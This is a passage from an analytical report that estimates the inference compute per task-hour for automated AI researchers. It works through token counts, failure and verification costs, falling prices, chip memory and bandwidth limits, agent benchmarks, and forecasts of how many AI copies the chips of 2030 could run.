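Quartz (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding uses 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat. If the count includes cached tokens, as counts for agents often do, agentic coding takes much less than 1,000 times as much computation.

Separating new tokens from cached ones also lets us check METR's range. SemiAnalysis reports that with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, some of its analysts' tasks cost roughly $7 to $30 for eight hours of human work, or about $1 to $4 per task-hour. The list price is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but SemiAnalysis paid an average of only $0.99 per million because over 90% of its input came from the cache, at $0.50 per million. At that average price, a task-hour used 0.9 to 3.8 million tokens.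 If a tenth of them were new, a task-hour used 90,000 to 380,000 new tokens.

Those numbers fall almost entirely within METR's range of 100,000 to 1 million, even though the model, the work and the method were different. The agreement suggests that a few hundred thousand new tokens is about right for an hour of routine professional work. It is weaker evidence about research, because SemiAnalysis's examples were jobs such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. The firm also chose which examples to publish.

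### Failures, checking and sub-agents

An agent that fails still uses compute. If every attempt costs the same, has the same chance of success, and someone catches the failures, then

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so a success takes four times as much compute as an attempt. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends that businesses do nearly the same calculation with money, dividing the full cost of the work, including human review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks that met the required standard. By this measure, a model with a higher price per token can be cheaper.

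The success rate can depend heavily on how long a model thinks. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents solved one task 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% of the time at high effort when given only the original bug report. At low effort, an agent would need an average of 2.1 attempts per success, so low effort saves compute only if each attempt uses less than about half as much as one at high effort.

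Long projects make this worse, unless the agent checks its work along the way. If a project has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, the chance that all 20 go right is 0.95^20, or 36%. An agent that checked only the final result would have to do the whole project 2.8 times on average. If it checked every step and repeated only those that went wrong, it would do just 5% more work on average than a perfect agent, plus the compute used for the checks.

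Checking an attempt can take little compute in programming, where a test suite runs in seconds, but in research it may take as much as the original work, since the surest way to confirm an experimental result is to run the experiment again. The chips that run the experiment count as experiment compute, but an agent still has to use inference compute to set it up and interpret it. With checks included, the compute per success is (attempt + check) ÷ success rate. If a check takes half as much compute as an attempt and half the attempts succeed, each success takes three times the compute of a single attempt.

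When a checker misses failures, the work appears to take less compute than it does. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed and the checker accepts a tenth of the failures. It then accepts 37% of attempts, so each accepted result takes an average of 2.7 attempts instead of 3.3, but 19% of the accepted results are wrong. In AI research, a wrong result may waste far more effort than went into producing it, because other work will build on it.

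Dividing by the success rate is also wrong when failures aren't random. An agent that succeeds on half of all tasks might have a 50% chance on each one, or it might always succeed on half of them and never on the rest. In the second case retrying doesn't help, and if no model can do a task to the required standard, no number of tokens is enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, according to its *Publications* list.

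Splitting a job among sub-agents also takes more compute, because each one starts its own session and has to read the background. If ten sub-agents each read 50,000 tokens about the same codebase, that adds 500,000 new tokens, more than SemiAnalysis's analysts seem to have needed for a whole task-hour. The sub-agents can avoid most of this if their sessions start with exactly the same text, because they can then share one cached copy.

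Research probably needs several times as many new tokens per successful task-hour as METR's or SemiAnalysis's tasks. Three times is a reasonable guess, which matches both the 20-step project without intermediate checks and the 50% success rate with a check.

### Falling prices for a fixed level of performance

The compute needed for an hour of research work could change a great deal by 2030. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year (Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* has a summary). They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. Their cost includes all the tokens the model used, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs far more of them.

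Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that in the first half of 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 family reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model from the same company, reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. On the other four benchmarks, costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter for two sets of mathematics problems and by 39% to 43% a quarter for two sets of puzzles, one based on chess and the other on unfamiliar games.

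The decline slows with time. Costs fall by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut costs by factors of 75 and 4.7. One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early decline comes from lower profit, and the compute used per answer falls by less than the price.

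OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* similarly reports that Luna matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, but the figure comes from the company that sells Luna.

Independent estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9x to 900x a year, depending on the performance level, but it measured the price per token, not per finished answer.

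Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far slower decline. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. All of the fall came from better models arriving at similar prices. The quality-adjusted price did not fall in the last seven months of that period.

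A 40% fall makes tokens only 1.7 times cheaper in a year, far short of 13x. The two figures need not conflict, because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen, and withdrew a result reported in an August version of the paper. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the prices covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Zhu therefore concludes that the 13x figure cannot be tested with these data.

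The cheapest adequate model is the more relevant measure for a developer's own workforce, because a developer can move its agents to a new model overnight and pays for chips and electricity instead of list prices. I am less sure that the estimate applies to research, because benchmark questions have short answers that are already known, and companies can train their models for the test. Emberson and Roodman themselves warn that a good score is not the same as useful work.

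AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which accounts for part of any decline in inference prices. A projection of the chip stock in H100e already includes that gain, so it has to be divided out of the price decline to avoid counting it twice. Dividing by 1.3 reduces Emberson and Roodman's 13x a year to 10x, and the range that Gundlach and colleagues found to about 4x to 8x.

The compute needed for an hour of research work cannot keep falling by even 10x a year from today's level until 2030. If an hour of routine work took 10^17 FLOP in 2025, five years of that decline would bring it down to 10^12 FLOP, enough for a model the size of GPT-5 to generate three or four tokens. A much smaller model could generate more tokens with the same compute, but hardly enough for an hour of skilled work. Either the decline will slow a lot, or much of the apparent decline was not in compute.

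### Rising costs at the frontier

An automated researcher will probably be near the limit of what AI can do when it first appears, and work near that limit is expensive, so the price of a fixed level of performance is not enough to estimate its cost. With its GPT-5 results, METR published a chart of how long a task each model could complete, at a 50% success rate, for a given amount of money. GPT-5 costs about $13 per task-hour for 45-minute tasks and about $120 for two-hour tasks, as much as the human engineers. The two-hour tasks were 2.7 times as long as the 45-minute tasks but cost about 25 times as much in total. OpenAI's o3 cost around $350 per task-hour at its limit of an hour and a half.

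METR's prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been provisional, so these figures could be several times too high, but the shape of the cost curves matters more than their height. Human costs rise in proportion to task length, while each model's costs rise faster and faster until extra spending achieves almost nothing. Models on the chart that could manage longer tasks also tended to cost more per task-hour, even at their most economical point, though the correlation was weak and the sample small.

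Reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that much recent progress on benchmarks had been possible only with more costly models. The compute per task-hour in 2030 thus depends on how long before 2030 the first adequate system arrives, and on what its developer does with the savings as running it gets cheaper. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly, but a developer racing its competitors may prefer to use the same compute to run a better researcher.

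Suppose the first automated researcher uses 3 million new tokens per task-hour. This is the top of METR's range, multiplied by three to allow for failures and checking. If each token takes 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP, a task-hour takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, slightly more than the brain estimate. If that system arrives in 2028 and the compute it needs falls 4x a year, a task-hour will take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP by 2030. If the system doesn't arrive until 2030, or if the developer uses every saving to make the model more capable, a task-hour will still take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP.

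A central figure of 10^18 FLOP per task-hour lies between those two cases and corresponds to 1 million new tokens from a model with 500 billion active parameters. Anything from 10^17 to 10^19 seems plausible, and the lower end would require research to take about as little compute per task-hour as routine programming did for GPT-5.

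## How many copies a chip can serve, and at what speed

An H100e running at an assumed 10% of its 8-bit peak does 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. If a task-hour takes 10^18 FLOP, the chip completes about 0.7 task-hours every hour, which could mean one copy at 0.7x human speed or seven copies at 0.1x. Both the utilisation and the split between number of copies and speed depend on what limits the chip while it runs a model, which for AI agents is more often memory than arithmetic.

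### What limits a chip that serves many sessions

When a session receives new input, such as a file or a test result, the chip can process all the new tokens in parallel. This is called prefill. In decoding, the chip writes output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Epoch AI worked out how long calculating and moving data each take when Kimi K2.6 runs on a GB200 NVL72. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at four bits per weight. The GB200 NVL72 is an Nvidia rack that links 72 chips. It has 13.4 TB of HBM and can move 576 TB a second from that memory to its processors. Since a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, Epoch AI assumes that each step takes as long as the slower of the two.

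Arithmetic speed limits how fast the rack can read new tokens. At its peak, the rack needs about 1 millisecond to process 8,000 new tokens for one session, and 100 milliseconds to do the same for each of a hundred sessions. Moving the weights from memory takes only 0.9 milliseconds, and the rack does it once for all hundred sessions.

Bandwidth limits how fast a rack can write tokens. For every token, the rack has to move all 500 GB of weights, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one session's token takes less than a microsecond. A rack serving a single session would leave its processors idle more than 99.9% of the time. Adding a second session takes almost no extra time, because the only extra data the rack has to move is that session's KV cache, which takes half a microsecond when the session is 8,500 tokens long.

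Operators can put the idle processors to work by having them read one group's input while the rack writes another group's output. If each of B sessions reads 8,000 new tokens and writes 1,000, the time for the whole batch is then

time = the larger of 1.5 × B milliseconds and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

With up to about 870 sessions, bandwidth limits the rack's speed, and each extra session increases its total output. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and extra sessions only slow the others down. Longer inputs take more arithmetic, so the threshold falls to 130 sessions when each request has 25,000 new tokens.

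Agents reach the arithmetic limit later than in Epoch AI's calculation, which counts all input as new, because they get over 90% of their input from the KV cache. But they need memory to hold those caches. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, so a session of 100,000 tokens takes up 3.5 GB. The rack has 12.9 TB left after loading the weights, enough for about 3,700 such sessions, or 51 per chip.

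A chip with more memory can hold disproportionately more sessions, because the weights take up the same space either way. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis benchmark, tested servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A B300 chip has 50% more HBM than a B200, but the B300 server could keep 43 million tokens of KV cache in HBM and the B200 server only 22 million. Eight B200s have about 1.5 TB of HBM in total, and eight B300s have about 2.3 TB. If the weights take up 0.8 TB, the space left for caches roughly doubles, from 0.7 TB to 1.5 TB.

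Operators can also move caches to a server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. The B200 server in that test found 73% of its cached input in HBM and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. On the H200, an older chip with less HBM, heavy use of ordinary memory made delays unreasonably long as the number of users grew.

The links between chips matter because a big model has to be spread over many chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on one eight-chip B200 server. A rack of 72 GB300s (Nvidia's name for B300 chips in a linked rack) has 20.7 TB of memory. Kimi K3's weights would take up 1.4 TB of that if stored at four bits per parameter, and nearly all the rest could hold caches. Quilici and colleagues consider Kimi K3 about the same size as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, so large linked groups are probably normal for frontier models.

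When work is spread over several chips, they spend time exchanging results, and a session's cache may be on the wrong chip. In one AgentX test of another model, MiniMax M3, each of four chips kept a private quarter of the cache, so when a session came back to a different chip, its whole history had to be processed again. The chips found only 29% of the input in the cache, although 96% could have been there.

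### More copies or faster copies

A copy that writes 50 tokens a second writes 180,000 an hour. If a task-hour takes 300,000 written tokens, the copy works at 180,000/300,000 = 0.6x human speed. (In the agent logs from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, 35% to 45% of new tokens were output, so 300,000 written tokens go with roughly 670,000 to 850,000 new tokens in all, somewhat below the central figure of 1 million.)

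How many copies can a rack run at that speed? Epoch AI compared its model of the hardware with 111 real test runs and found that chips achieve about 30% of their peak bandwidth, counting the time they spend communicating with one another. Each step also has a fixed delay of around 5 milliseconds. The time a copy takes to write one token is therefore

(weights + copies × cache per copy) ÷ usable bandwidth + 5 milliseconds

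For Kimi K2.6 with 100,000-token sessions on the GB200 rack, the weights are 0.5 TB, each cache is 3.5 GB and the usable bandwidth is 173 TB a second. The arithmetic for new input is small enough to ignore here.

| Copies on the rack | Copies per chip | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Serial speed | Task-hours per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 123 | 1,200 | 1.5x | 15 |
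| 100 | 1.4 | 101 | 10,100 | 1.2x | 120 |
| 600 | 8 | 50 | 30,000 | 0.6x | 360 |
| 3,700 | 51 | 12 | 45,000 | 0.14x | 540 |

Going from 10 to 100 copies slows each one by less than a fifth, because the rack spends most of its time moving weights, which all the copies share, or waiting out the fixed delay. By 600 copies, it spends most of its time moving caches, which are separate for each copy. Filling the memory with copies gets 50% more total work out of the rack than running 600 copies, but each copy runs at a quarter of the speed.

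Developers can improve on these numbers with speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the rack moves the weights and caches once for several tokens. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple generation speed for a fixed number of sessions. The gain disappears when arithmetic is already the limit, because checking the predictions takes extra arithmetic.

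In real tests, raising the speed of each copy can reduce the number of copies much more than in this calculation. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* gives 10,203 tokens a second per GB300 chip when each user gets 63 tokens a second, 1,685 at 103, and 731 at 143. Going from 63 to 143, a 2.3-fold increase, cuts the chip's output by a factor of 14 and the number of users it can serve at once by a factor of about 32. SemiAnalysis found a smaller drop at lower speeds and on a different setup, where a B300 loses a bit under half its output when the speed per user rises from 40 to 75 tokens a second.

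Published speeds also usually cover only the time a model spends writing. In the AgentX sessions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median reply was 413 tokens, which takes 8.3 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second. If the reply starts after two seconds and the agent then waits one second for a tool such as a test to finish, the turn takes 11.3 seconds. One second is the median tool delay in a benchmark that NVIDIA describes. With these delays, the copy averages 37 tokens a second and works at 0.44x human speed instead of 0.6x.

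### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI built the Inference Performance Index because H100e counts leave out most of what limits an agent. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. The index estimates how many agent requests, each with 262,000 cached tokens, a chip can serve at once.

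*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that, by this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. On 8-bit arithmetic, a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e and an H200 as one, so the GB300 serves 3.2 times as many agents per H100e. The GB300 has about twice the H200's memory and about 1.7 times its bandwidth, but neither alone can account for an eightfold gain. Much of the rest probably comes from linking more chips together. With a model that takes up 0.8 TB, a server of eight H200s has about 41 GB per chip left for caches, while a rack of 72 GB300s has 276 GB per chip, nearly seven times as much. The GB300 can also do 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 cannot.

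The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The ratios between chips may be more reliable than the absolute numbers if the software falls short by a similar amount on each chip. That is doubtful for older chips if engineers no longer tune software for them.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) applies the index to all the AI chips sold so far. It estimates that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, accounted for about 73% of the capacity for agents but 50% of peak arithmetic. Google's latest TPUs added about 14% of the capacity for agents.

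It would be a mistake to extend that gap to 2030. Epoch AI itself expects growth to slow, because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. It also expects the next step in Nvidia's range, from the GB300 to the VR200 of the Rubin generation, to bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip instead of eight. (NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin racks lead a new industry benchmark of agent workloads, MLPerf Endpoints.)

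The 2.2-fold gain may be smaller than the increase in arithmetic speed. Nvidia quotes 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Rubin on 4-bit numbers, 3.3 times the GB300's figure. If a Rubin chip's H100e count rises in the same proportion, Rubin will serve a third fewer agents per H100e than the GB300. A projection for 2030 should therefore start from roughly the GB300's number of copies per H100e and assume no further gains from hardware.

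### Measured agents per chip and per megawatt

Two benchmarks now replay real agent sessions on physical hardware. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test built from coding agents' work on public software projects. A session can run for 200 turns, and the average request has about 27,000 tokens of input. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a speed target, then searches for the highest number the system can sustain at that target.

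The speed targets for DeepSeek V4 Pro are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. Three quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must start producing output within 10, 5 or 3 seconds respectively. Without these conditions, any system could appear to serve a huge number of agents by running each one very slowly.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in the first results, GB300 chips sustained 61,400 agents per megawatt, or 57.5 per chip, while H200 chips sustained 2,600 per megawatt, or 1.4 per chip. Those figures are probably for the slowest speed target, since 57.5 agents each writing at 180 tokens a second would need over 10,000 tokens a second from one chip. Forkast gives a higher figure for the GB300, 91,507 agents per megawatt, and specifies a speed of 20 tokens a second. That is about 86 agents per chip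 if each chip draws the same power as in Wccftech's figures.

The per-megawatt figures count only the power drawn by the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking and cooling, so a megawatt of data centre would serve at most about 25,000 agents on the first results, or 37,000 on the higher figure.

On these numbers, the GB300 serves 41 times as many agents per chip as the H200, while Epoch AI's index puts the ratio at eight. The choice of model explains some of the gap, because DeepSeek V4 Pro leaves so little memory for caches on an H200 server. Tuning may explain much of the rest, because Nvidia supplied the GB300 setup, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 setup itself and warns that it may have more room for improvement. Epoch AI's ratio therefore seems the better guide to how the chips themselves compare.

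AgentX replays SemiAnalysis's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These sessions are much longer than AgentPerf's, with a median request of 88,000 input tokens and one request in ten above 272,000. A server of eight B300s handled 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip, with 91% of its input already in HBM. A server of eight B200s had already spilled caches into ordinary memory at 196 sessions, or 24.5 per chip. AgentX has no fixed speed target, but Quilici and colleagues say that in most live services nine out of ten replies start within 0.2 to 5 seconds.

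Without reused caches, a chip can serve far fewer sessions at once. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports tests with single requests of 8,000 new tokens. At 75 tokens a second per user, a B300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro generated 247 tokens a second in total, enough for 3.3 sessions writing at once. At 100 tokens a second per user, it generated 193 tokens a second, enough for 1.9 sessions.

Kimi K3 is a better stand-in for a frontier model. On the AgentX sessions, a GB300 processes 8,047 tokens a second when each user gets 50 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*. Only around 0.5% to 1% of AgentX tokens are output, and the 8,047 figure probably includes cached input. If it does, the chip generates 40 to 80 output tokens a second, enough for one or two copies.

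| Test | Model | Chip | Sessions per chip | Tokens per second, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPerf, first results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | H200 | 1.4 | probably 20 |
| AgentPerf, first results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 57.5 | probably 20 |
| AgentPerf, higher figure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | about 86 | 20 |
| AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro | B200 | 24.5 | no target |
| AgentX | DeepSeek V4 Pro | B300 | 48 | no target |
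| Single requests, all input new | DeepSeek V4 Pro | B300 | 3.3 | 75 |
| Single requests, all input new | DeepSeek V4 Pro | B300 | 1.9 | 100 |
| AgentX | Kimi K3 | GB300 | 1 to 2 (estimated) | 50 |

The rows count slightly different things. AgentPerf and AgentX include sessions that are waiting for a tool, whose caches take up memory while the chip writes nothing for them. The last three rows count only sessions that are writing. Even so, most of the difference between rows comes from the model and the speed. If a task-hour takes 300,000 written tokens, a copy writing 20 tokens a second does at most a quarter of a task-hour per hour. The 86 agents on one chip would then match at most about 20 people at their desks, and only if DeepSeek V4 Pro could do the work.

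### Epoch AI's estimate for the chips shipped through 2027

Li and Bye made the largest recent estimate of how many agents the world's chips could run. They calculated how many GB300s manufacturers could make with the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, because HBM limits AI chip production. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each GB300 could run at once. Each of their agents is a copy as this report uses the term.

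The chips of 2030 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of today's most capable models. Running nonstop, these copies would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

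Based on the two results, a frontier copy takes between 11 and 58 times as much hardware as a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a GB300 runs 57.5 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, as in the first AgentPerf results, it would run between one and five frontier copies. At 57.5 copies per chip, 1.9 billion copies would need 33 million chips, or about 83 million H100e. That is reasonably close to the roughly 110 million H100e that the central case for the chip stock adds over those three years.

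One to five copies per GB300 is 0.4 to 2 per H100e. The lower part of that range matches the estimate for Kimi K3. The FLOP calculation gives a similar result, since an H100e that completes 0.7 task-hours an hour could be running 1.4 copies at half human speed. The three estimates share some assumptions about how many tokens work takes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, about one frontier copy per H100e, at roughly half human speed, seems a fair central estimate.

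Li and Bye's totals are an upper limit on how many copies of today's models the chips could run. The totals assume that all the hardware shipped in three years runs agents, with none used for training or experiments. Li and Bye acknowledge that delays in building data centres could also delay the use of some chips, and they doubt that customers would pay for so many agents. If only 20% of the hardware served paying customers at today's prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, whereas the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. A developer that runs agents for its own research doesn't need to sell their services, but it still needs enough revenue to pay for the chips.

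The estimate also doesn't account for speed. It measures "hours worked", so an hour of a copy's work counts the same as an hour of a person's, however quickly the copy works. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. At half human speed, 171 million copies would do the work of about 360 million full-time employees instead of 700 million.

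### AI 2027 and specialised inference chips

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast far faster copies, with a million running at 50 times human speed on 1 million H100e. The detailed table behind that headline figure lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is about 32 times human speed by the forecast's measure of 10 words a second. Total output is 2.6 times higher in the headline figure than in the table.

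In the forecast, most of the copies run on a hypothetical inference chip that the developer designs with the help of its own AI. The chip has the computing power of 100 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 200. It holds 17.8 TB of HBM4e, a future generation of high-bandwidth memory, and costs $600,000.

The forecast covers two extremes for 1,000 of these chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. In the one with the most copies, each chip holds the whole model, which takes up 5 TB at four bits per weight and leaves 11 TB for caches. At 25 GB per copy, that is enough for 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in total. The chip has to move all 16 TB each time its copies write one token each, so at 720 TB a second each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

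Copies run fastest when ten chips share one model and serve only ten copies. Each token then requires moving about 5.3 TB at 7,200 TB a second, so each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second, but the same 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies. Running copies 30 times as fast reduces their number 440-fold. The forecast assumes that the developer values the number of copies and their speed about equally, so it falls between these extremes.

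More than a year later, some of the forecast's assumptions look more accurate than others. The hardware total looks about right. The forecast gives the leading developer 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, and OpenAI's power forecast implies around 22 million.

The forecast's bandwidth looks too high for general-purpose chips. A GB300 moves 8 TB a second and counts as 2.5 H100e, so it has slightly less bandwidth per H100e than an H100, while the forecast's chip has twice as much. The forecast also leaves out most of the losses that Epoch AI measured. Using only 30% of peak bandwidth would cut speeds by more than two thirds, although speculative decoding could recover most of that speed.

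The forecast's two errors about cache size partly cancel out. It assumed sessions of 20,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the median request in AgentX, but it also assumed that each token takes up 1.25 MB, while Kimi K2.6 stores a token in about 35 KB. A 100,000-token session of Kimi K2.6 therefore takes up 3.5 GB, a seventh of the 25 GB that the forecast allowed for a 20,000-token session. Part of that difference is because Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and the forecast's model has 10 trillion.

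The forecast's boldest assumption is that better algorithms will shrink the developer's best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while raising its ability from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. Models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters already exist, so the size is realistic, but this doesn't show that a model of that size can do a researcher's job, let alone surpass every researcher. The falling price of reaching a given benchmark score is only indirect evidence that it can.

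Ability aside, the number of copies looks plausible, but the speed does not. A million H100e is 400,000 GB300 chips, which could run 400,000 to 2 million frontier copies at one to five per chip. But each copy would write perhaps 50 tokens a second, while 50 times human thinking speed requires about 670.

A copy's thinking speed also differs from its working speed. If a task-hour takes 300,000 written tokens, a copy writing 670 tokens a second completes eight task-hours an hour. A million such copies would complete 8 million task-hours an hour, about a sixth of the 50 million that a literal reading of the forecast suggests.

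Specialised chips could close some of the gap in speed. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that no single kind of chip suits all agents, because different tasks and models need very different ratios of arithmetic to memory bandwidth and capacity. It cites inference chips such as Nvidia's Rubin CPX as early signs of specialisation. A developer could, for example, use chips with high arithmetic throughput to read input and chips with high memory bandwidth to write output.

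Cerebras's WSE-3 is the most extreme design for speed. It is a processor the size of a silicon wafer, and it keeps its data in SRAM, which is memory built into the processor. AI 2027 lists its bandwidth as 21,000 TB a second, over 2,600 times a GB300's, but its memory capacity as only 44 GB. A model with 2 trillion parameters at four bits each would need 23 wafers to hold its weights, at $2 million to $3 million per wafer. Each further wafer could hold the caches of about 12 copies, if each cache were the size of Kimi K2.6's at 100,000 tokens, so each copy would add $170,000 to $250,000 to the cost.

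A GB300 costs about $62,500 including its share of the building and equipment, or $12,500 to $62,500 per frontier copy. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore buy between 3 and 20 times as many copies on GB300s as on wafers, even before counting the cost of the wafers that hold the weights. Wafers make sense for a few copies whose work everyone else is waiting for, but they are an expensive way to run a large workforce.

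## Estimating copies from the compute that trained the model

Many of the best-known estimates of how many AI workers could run are based on the compute that trained the model rather than on details of chips and memory. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, and the developer can run the finished model on the same chips once training ends. Training takes so much more arithmetic than running one copy that those chips can run an enormous number of copies.

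### Three tokens for every training token

For each token of training text, the chips first run the token through the model to get a prediction, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. They then work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
inference compute per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

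Dividing the first by the second gives the number of tokens the finished model could process with the compute that trained it:

tokens = 3 × training tokens

The size of the model cancels out of the estimate. A developer that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could process 45 trillion tokens on the same chips in the next 100 days, whether the model had 10 billion parameters or 10 trillion. Training the larger model in 100 days takes more chips, but processing each token with it takes proportionally more arithmetic.

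Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for GPT-4 in 2023. He assumed that OpenAI spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP on training over 115 days, which fits a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so the same chips could generate 30 trillion tokens in 115 days. That is about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies writing 10 tokens a second each. Each copy would write 36,000 tokens an hour, close to the 30,000 implied by Epoch AI's figure for human thought.

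### A training run of 2030

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered limits on electricity, chip production and training data, as well as the delays that build up when a model has to process its training data in sequence. Electricity was the tightest limit, allowing 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP if a developer spread the run over many American data centres.

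Turning that compute into copies requires the number of training tokens. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens per parameter, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. With that ratio,

parameters = √(2 × 10^29 ÷ (6 × 20)) ≈ 41 trillion
training tokens = 20 × 41 trillion ≈ 820 trillion

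There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so

3 × 820 trillion ÷ 8.64 million ≈ 280 million tokens a second

At 10 tokens a second each, that is 28 million copies. The 820 trillion training tokens fall within Epoch AI's projection that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion would be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated use of the same text.

The largest run of 2030 may be somewhat bigger. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a thousand times that is 5 × 10^29. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a developer with more compute splits the increase equally between a larger model and more training tokens, so the number of copies grows only with the square root of the compute. A run 2.5 times as large therefore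 gives 1.6 times as many copies, or 45 million.

The length of the training run matters more, because a developer that takes longer over the same run needs fewer chips, and those chips can run fewer copies afterwards. Epoch AI considered runs of two to nine months. A two-month run would give 47 million copies, and a nine-month run would give 10 million. For its electricity estimate, Epoch AI assumed that runs in 2030 would last about three times as long as the 72 days Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B. That length would give 13 million copies, so 28 million may already be too high.

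### Correcting the estimate

Chips usually achieve lower utilisation in inference than in training, because memory slows inference down. The shortcut leaves out this difference. If chips reach 40% of peak in training and 10% in inference, the estimate falls from 28 million copies to 7 million.

Sparse models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, which pushes the number of copies back up. *Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024) illustrates this with GPT-4, which has 1.76 trillion parameters according to a widely repeated estimate. The chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 52,000 copies at 13.3 tokens a second if the model used all its parameters for every token, or 518,000 if it used a tenth of them.

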